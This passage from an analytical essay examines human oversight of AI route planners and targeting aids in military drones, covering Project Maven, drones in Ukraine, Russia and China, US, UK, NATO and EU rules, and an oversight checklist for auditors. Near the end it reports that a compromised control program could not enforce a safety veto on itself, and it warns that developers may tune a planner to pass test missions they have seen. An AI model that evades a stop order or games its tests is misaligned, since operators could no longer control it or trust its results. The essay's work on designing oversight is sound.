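Kraus, reviewing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes Maven's first use in Somalia at the end of 2017, when special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some value in it. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, so a planner that sent a drone to investigate each one would have wasted most of its flights.

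Those models are now nine years old. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but neither CSIS nor Kraus gives a current error rate. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement of either.

Steckler cites an official's claim that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. That is about one every 17 seconds, but we can't tell how long each target gets without knowing how many people share the work. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may have been rubber-stamping or an expert confirming easy cases, and the rate at which the officer correctly rejected the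 algorithm's suggestions would show which.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

In Ukraine, software mostly helps a pilot finish a flight. Steckler says every unmanned system there still needs at least one human pilot, including the swarms, which remain immature. Some drones can navigate without GPS or, if the link drops, continue towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Steckler cites a 2025 finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. This is strong evidence that letting software continue after jamming can help, but these are mainly attack drones on short flights, and reaching a chosen target is much simpler than deciding where to look. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration, with human oversight still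 critical in decisions to engage.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by Bondar (2026), concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run AI but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. If they are right, nobody can override a V2U after launch, and the only human check comes before take-off. The evidence comes from one side in the war, although missing parts are easier to verify than claims about what a drone was meant to do. The V2U is an attack drone, so it shows that a force is willing to give up the override, but not that Russia has done so for reconnaissance.

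Chinese claims are broader and harder to check. In *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展* ("AI Empowers the Development of Unmanned Reconnaissance Aircraft"), published in the Chinese military's newspaper, Zhang and Chen (2026) write that reconnaissance drones can plan routes, classify targets, judge threats and avoid air defences without live control from the ground. They name no Chinese drone that does this and give no test results. They also repeat a story, credited to unnamed foreign media, that a Russian Geran-4 drone located Ukrainian aircraft and guided an attack on them within tens of seconds. The article is good evidence of what the Chinese military wants its readers to expect from such drones, but not of what the drones can do.

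### Override rates and near misses

None of these accounts of CODE, Maven or the drones used in Ukraine, Russia and China includes figures for how often operators override AI-chosen routes, or how often a bad route nearly caused a loss. Some armed forces may publish such figures, but there is no known operational rate to compare with the simulator results.

Secrecy is part of the reason. Kraus notes that Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, and that its budget is classified. The public also learns about failures selectively. Uruzgan and Kabul led to inquiries because people died, but if an analyst talks a crew out of a mistake, or an operator turns a drone away from a border in time, there may be no inquiry or public record. We can therefore learn a lot from the known cases about how oversight fails, but very little about how often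 it works.

The rate at which operators override the planner would be useful only with context. If a force reported that operators had changed 300 of 10,000 routes, the planner might have been excellent, the operators might have stopped checking, or the link might have been too slow for them to object. To distinguish these explanations, the force would also have to report how many proposals the operators opened, how many of the 300 changes turned out to be right, and how many orders reached the drone too late. The last figure is the easiest to obtain because it requires only the time the operator sent each order, the time the drone received it, and the drone's position when it did.

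## What do rules and design guidance require of oversight?

The best-known American rule on military autonomy doesn't cover unarmed reconnaissance drones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms, whether a person or software flies them. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also exempted "unarmed, unmanned platforms". A commentary on the 2023 text from the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) gives an unarmed surveillance drone as an example of an excluded system.

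This scope could change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A programme that relies on the exemption for unarmed drones therefore has to check each new version. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders will find it hard to tell what difference any revision makes.

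The directive also binds only the Defense Department. It doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

### When the drone carries weapons or feeds a strike

Adding missiles to the aircraft brings it under the directive, even if the route planner stays the same. How much the directive then requires depends on who selects the targets.

| The drone and its job | Status under the 2023 directive | Main consequence |
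|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, collects intelligence | Excluded | The directive imposes no duties |
| Unarmed, finds targets for a separate weapon | Unclear | Depends on whether officials count its software as part of a weapon system |
| Armed, attacks only targets an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Testing, training and display requirements |
| Armed, can select and attack targets by itself | Autonomous weapon system | The same requirements, and usually senior approval before development and again before fielding |

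A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input belongs in the last row even if an operator can stop it, because the directive still classes it as autonomous.

Several of the requirements for armed drones would help with routing as well. The display has to show which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take, which would let the operator tell a drone waiting for approval from one about to turn. Operators need training in the system's limits under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. The Department of Defense also requires further tests when the software changes, and monitoring to spot when a change in the design or the operating environment makes more tests necessary.

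These duties still concern the use of force. The directive defines failure broadly enough to include jamming, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines. But its requirement that designers minimise failures is a requirement to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level. If an armed drone films an empty bridge because its planner sent it there two hours late, the mission has failed, but no unintended attack has occurred.

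The second row of the table is the hardest case. Suppose a drone chooses its own route to a village, labels a car as hostile and sends the position to an artillery unit. The drone is an unarmed platform, which suggests that the directive excludes it. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes software that finds, tracks or prioritises targets, or cues them to an operator, as long as a person still selects what to attack. Some of the directive's duties therefore apply if officials regard the drone's software as part of the artillery system, but not if they regard it as a separate intelligence tool.

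CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the June memorandum, argues for treating the whole AI-supported chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would close the gap, and Uruzgan and Kabul are good reasons to close it, since in both cases the mistakes began with what people thought the video showed. But most reconnaissance feeds a strike only occasionally, and nobody knows before take-off which flights will. A workable rule could apply to any planner whose output can reach a targeting system, whether or not it does on a given day. Whatever officials decide, the law of war obliges the people who order an attack to take feasible precautions to verify the target.

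### Rules that cover all military AI

The rules that matter most for an unarmed drone are those on AI in general. The White House memorandum applies to AI across the American military and intelligence agencies, whether or not the system is armed. It requires these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to a definition of human oversight, but it does not specify how quickly a person has to correct errors or how many they have to catch.

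The same memorandum bans unauthorised or unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for preventing it. But the privacy protections it names are those of American citizens, so it offers little to townspeople abroad whom a drone records on its way to a bridge. It also creates no rights enforceable in court. Its main purpose is to speed up deployment. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, and DefenseScoop describes it as reversing several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

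Congress may add firmer duties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would require systems to let people supervise them, step in or shut them down, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. Systems would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The requirement to record target selection suggests that the drafters mainly had weapons in mind.

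The draft's most useful idea for reconnaissance is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered unarmed drones, it would begin to supply the operational record that is missing today. But a committee draft is not binding unless it becomes law, and the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut in the same year.

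British policy has a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to a route planner even on an unarmed drone. It implements five ethical principles, including clear human responsibility and an appropriate understanding of the system by the people who work with it. A British programme would therefore have to specify who is responsible for a bad route. Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 is departmental policy, not legislation.

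NATO's principles for responsible AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, also cover defence AI in general. Borghoff and colleagues name four of them as relevant to drone swarms: responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, and governability. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles set goals for governments, and each ally has to turn them into tests and procedures.

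The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit oversight duty, but it doesn't apply here. Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, while Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on how a system is used, the Act could apply if a border police force borrowed the same drone and planner. The planner would then need human oversight under Article 14 if the new use counted as high-risk.

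Of these sets of rules, only the EU Act doesn't cover a planner for unarmed drones. The others require control, responsibility and testing, but in terms so broad that a programme could claim to comply by giving one overloaded operator an "accept" button and a "stop" button.

### What human-factors guidance adds

Guidance on human factors is more specific about what people can do. The most detailed official American guidance is *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies report for the Air Force Research Laboratory by a committee that Mica Endsley chaired. It treats people and AI as a team in which the people need to know what the AI is doing as it acts. The committee distinguishes this real-time transparency from explanations given after a decision. An AI planner that explains past routes well could still leave an operator unaware that the drone is turning.

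Much of the committee's guidance is a research agenda with 57 objectives rather than a list of proven remedies. Transparency, for example, hasn't reliably helped people reject bad advice.

The US military's human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, is closer to a rule. Revision H, from 2020, sets design criteria for controls, displays, alarms and workspaces, and it binds a manufacturer when the purchase contract cites it. It makes no exception for unarmed aircraft, so a buyer can use it to require a usable control station where the weapons directive requires nothing. Criteria like these help an operator read an alert and reach the right control, but an operator at a station that meets all of them could still accept each route after two seconds.

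Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to define effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Under their definition, oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to named people and train them. Those people must monitor the system and be able to intervene, so they need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Oversight is effective, on this definition, if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

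The framework separates the task from the oversight of the task. In one of its examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans and a radiologist uses its output to make a diagnosis. Overseeing that work is a different job. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for any decline in the tool's accuracy over time. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which would look like this for drones that film a bridge:

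| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The operator | Each route the planner proposes | Rejects the route or redraws it |
| Systemic | The unit's analysts and the planner's developers | Missed targets, overrides and near misses over several weeks | Fix a data feed, retrain the model or add staff |
| Compliance | An inspector from outside the unit | Logs, test results and training records | Orders a retest or withdraws the planner |

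Nearly all the experiments on drone routing cover the first layer, where some errors are not visible. An operator who sees one drone arrive late at one bridge cannot tell that the planner underestimates headwinds everywhere, but an analyst with a month of flight records could find the error in an afternoon.

The framework also sets three standards of success, each harder than the one before. In a handover, the person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices wrong output that the AI has not flagged. In synergy, the person catches errors and leaves good output alone reliably enough that the two together do better than either could alone. A force should say which standard it expects, because each needs different evidence. Practising emergencies can show that operators manage a handover, but showing synergy requires a break-even calculation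 with a measured hit rate and correct rejection rate.

Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An operator who has 30 seconds to issue a veto over a link that takes 15 seconds each way is in that position, because the delay leaves no time to decide.

### A checklist for auditors

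An auditor needs requirements that make it clear when a programme has failed to meet them. The eight below come from the rules, the guidance and the experiments. The experiments tested their requirements separately and mostly on students, so the results don't show how much a working unit would gain from adopting all of them.

| Requirement | What an auditor would ask for | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
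| Staffing for peak workload | The number of decisions in the busiest ten minutes, and who was free to make them | Experiments on workload. The number of staff is expert judgement |
| Practice with wrong recommendations | Training records with bad routes in them, including some caused by missing data | A rule for armed drones requires training in a system's limits. This form of it is expert judgement |
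| Seeded errors | The unit's correct rejection rate and its hit rate | Experiments supply the method. Using it in service is expert judgement |
| Logged reasons | A record of each proposal, the decision and the reason | General rules require traceability. Recording reasons is expert judgement |
| Protected review time | A minimum time for each kind of decision, beside the times people took | Experiments on time pressure. The minimum itself is expert judgement |
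| Agreed behaviour on lost links | A written default, and results from exercises with the link cut | A rule for armed drones covers failed links. The choice of default is expert judgement |
| Retests after model updates | Results for the exact version in use, on the drone's own computer | A rule for armed drones, supported by one experiment on small models |
| A stop that bypasses the planner | A test in which the planner ignores the order | Rules require a way to intervene. One simulation supports the bypass |

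The auditor should base staffing on the busiest ten minutes of the mission, because an average over the whole mission can hide an overload. Suppose an air-defence radar appears and the drones propose 12 route changes in those ten minutes, each taking 30 seconds to review. The reviews take six minutes, or 60% of one operator's time. If messages and detections already take 45%, the operator's workload is 105%. Adding a second operator would reduce it to about 53% each, before counting the time they spend coordinating.

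When utilisation reaches the common 70% limit, it is reasonable to ask the unit to show, using deliberately planted errors, that its people still catch bad routes at that pace. The limit is too uncertain to serve as a pass mark.

Training has to include planted bad routes because a good planner will rarely produce any. Some should be bad because of missing data, and instructors should tell operators afterwards which routes were bad. Without that feedback, operators may only learn to be suspicious.

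Measuring the correct rejection rate takes more planted errors than a programme might expect. If an operator rejects 12 of 20 bad routes, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 60 rejections out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The errors also have to be rare, because people who know that a third of the routes are wrong will check more carefully than they would on a real mission. If one route in 50 contains a planted error, 100 errors require 5,000 routes. A unit of 25 operators would reach that total after 200 routes each, which would give a fair measure of the unit, but each operator would have seen only four errors, too few to be of much use for grading individuals.

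Most of this can happen in simulators. Airport security goes further and inserts pictures of fictional weapons into real X-ray scans. A unit could similarly plant flawed routes during quiet missions, provided the software withdraws each one as soon as someone approves it, so it never reaches a drone. The unit should stop planting routes during an emergency.

**Logs.** Borghoff and colleagues built a simulated system in which each command carries a record that traces it back through the mission and the person who authorised it to the original sensor observations. Any planner's log could follow that model and also record when the operator opened the proposal and which version of the software made it. Operators can record the reason for a decision by choosing from a short menu, which makes the log useful for the systemic layer. If they often choose "the planner lacked information", someone should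 fix a data feed. If they often choose "wrong priority", the scoring formula may need new weights. If they often choose "I prefer another route", they could be turning down good routes out of habit.

A unit might allow 20 seconds to review a detour over open country and two minutes to review a route near a border. The auditor then compares these times with the approval times in the log. A median approval time of three seconds, together with a low correct rejection rate, is strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

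The simplest audit of lost-link procedures is to ask an operator where each drone will be after ten minutes without contact, then cut the link in an exercise and compare the answer with the drones' actual positions. If the operator can't answer, the written default hasn't made the drones' behavior predictable to the person overseeing them.

**Updates.** A planner can change without anyone in the unit touching it, particularly if it runs on a supplier's remote model. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The unit still has to find out how an approved change affects the planner's routes. If an updated planner completes 300 test missions without a bad route, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on missions of that kind is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below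 0.1% would take about 3,000 missions without a bad route. Developers shouldn't see all the test missions in advance, or they may tune the planner to pass them. Operators also need to know what changed, because they learned when to distrust the planner by using the old version.

Borghoff and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker forges a mission or takes over the software that controls a vehicle. The safety system's veto prevented every collision these attacks would have caused when a separate gate enforced it, but none when the compromised software had to enforce it on itself. The test ran in simulation and the veto was automatic, but a human stop order has the same weakness if it depends on the planning software to carry it out.

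### Do these demands slow operations?

One objection to oversight is that it takes time when the faster side may win. The White House memorandum criticizes bureaucracy in general for the same reason, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a serious case for faster planning.

However, most of the checklist takes no time during a mission. Training, retests and lost-link rules come before take-off, and audits come after landing. Seeding one error for every 49 genuine routes adds about 2% to the number of reviews. Protected review time causes the main delay, which a force can limit by exempting urgent moves away from a threat.

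Delays before a system enters service are a stronger objection. A planner with a better model may wait for testing while crews fly with the worse one, and a testing office that loses two-thirds of its budget will have a long queue. The best answer is to match the testing to the change. The Department of Defense already allows this for weapons, with automated tests and simulation wherever feasible and further tests tailored to whatever is new. A corrected map label might need an hour of automated test missions, while a new language model would need the full set of missions and some trials with operators.

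Poor access to data may hold AI planning back more than oversight does. In a study of two planning processes, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the greatest obstacle was getting data, much of which sits in individual units' spreadsheets and PowerPoint files. Easier access would speed up planning. It would also improve oversight, because many bad routes result from the planner not having relevant facts.

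### Do they reward needless overriding?

If a unit's inspectors look only at the correct rejection rate, the share of the AI's bad routes that an operator rejects, an operator can score 100% by rejecting every route. Targets for the number of overrides would be worse, because they don't distinguish overrides that correct a bad route from those that replace a good one.

Inspectors therefore have to measure the hit rate on the same missions and use both rates in the break-even calculation, weighting each kind of error by the harm it does. The planted errors also need to look like ordinary routes. If they all pass close to a radar, people will learn to reject any route that does.

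Logging can discourage operators from rejecting routes. If they have to type a reason for rejecting a route but can accept one with a click, the busiest operators will accept more. Requiring a reason for both removes that bias but adds work, so for routine routes it makes more sense to ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals and rejections. Commanders also have to let operators be wrong without being punished for it. An operator reprimanded for turning a drone away from a harmless tractor will probably let the next doubtful route go ahead.
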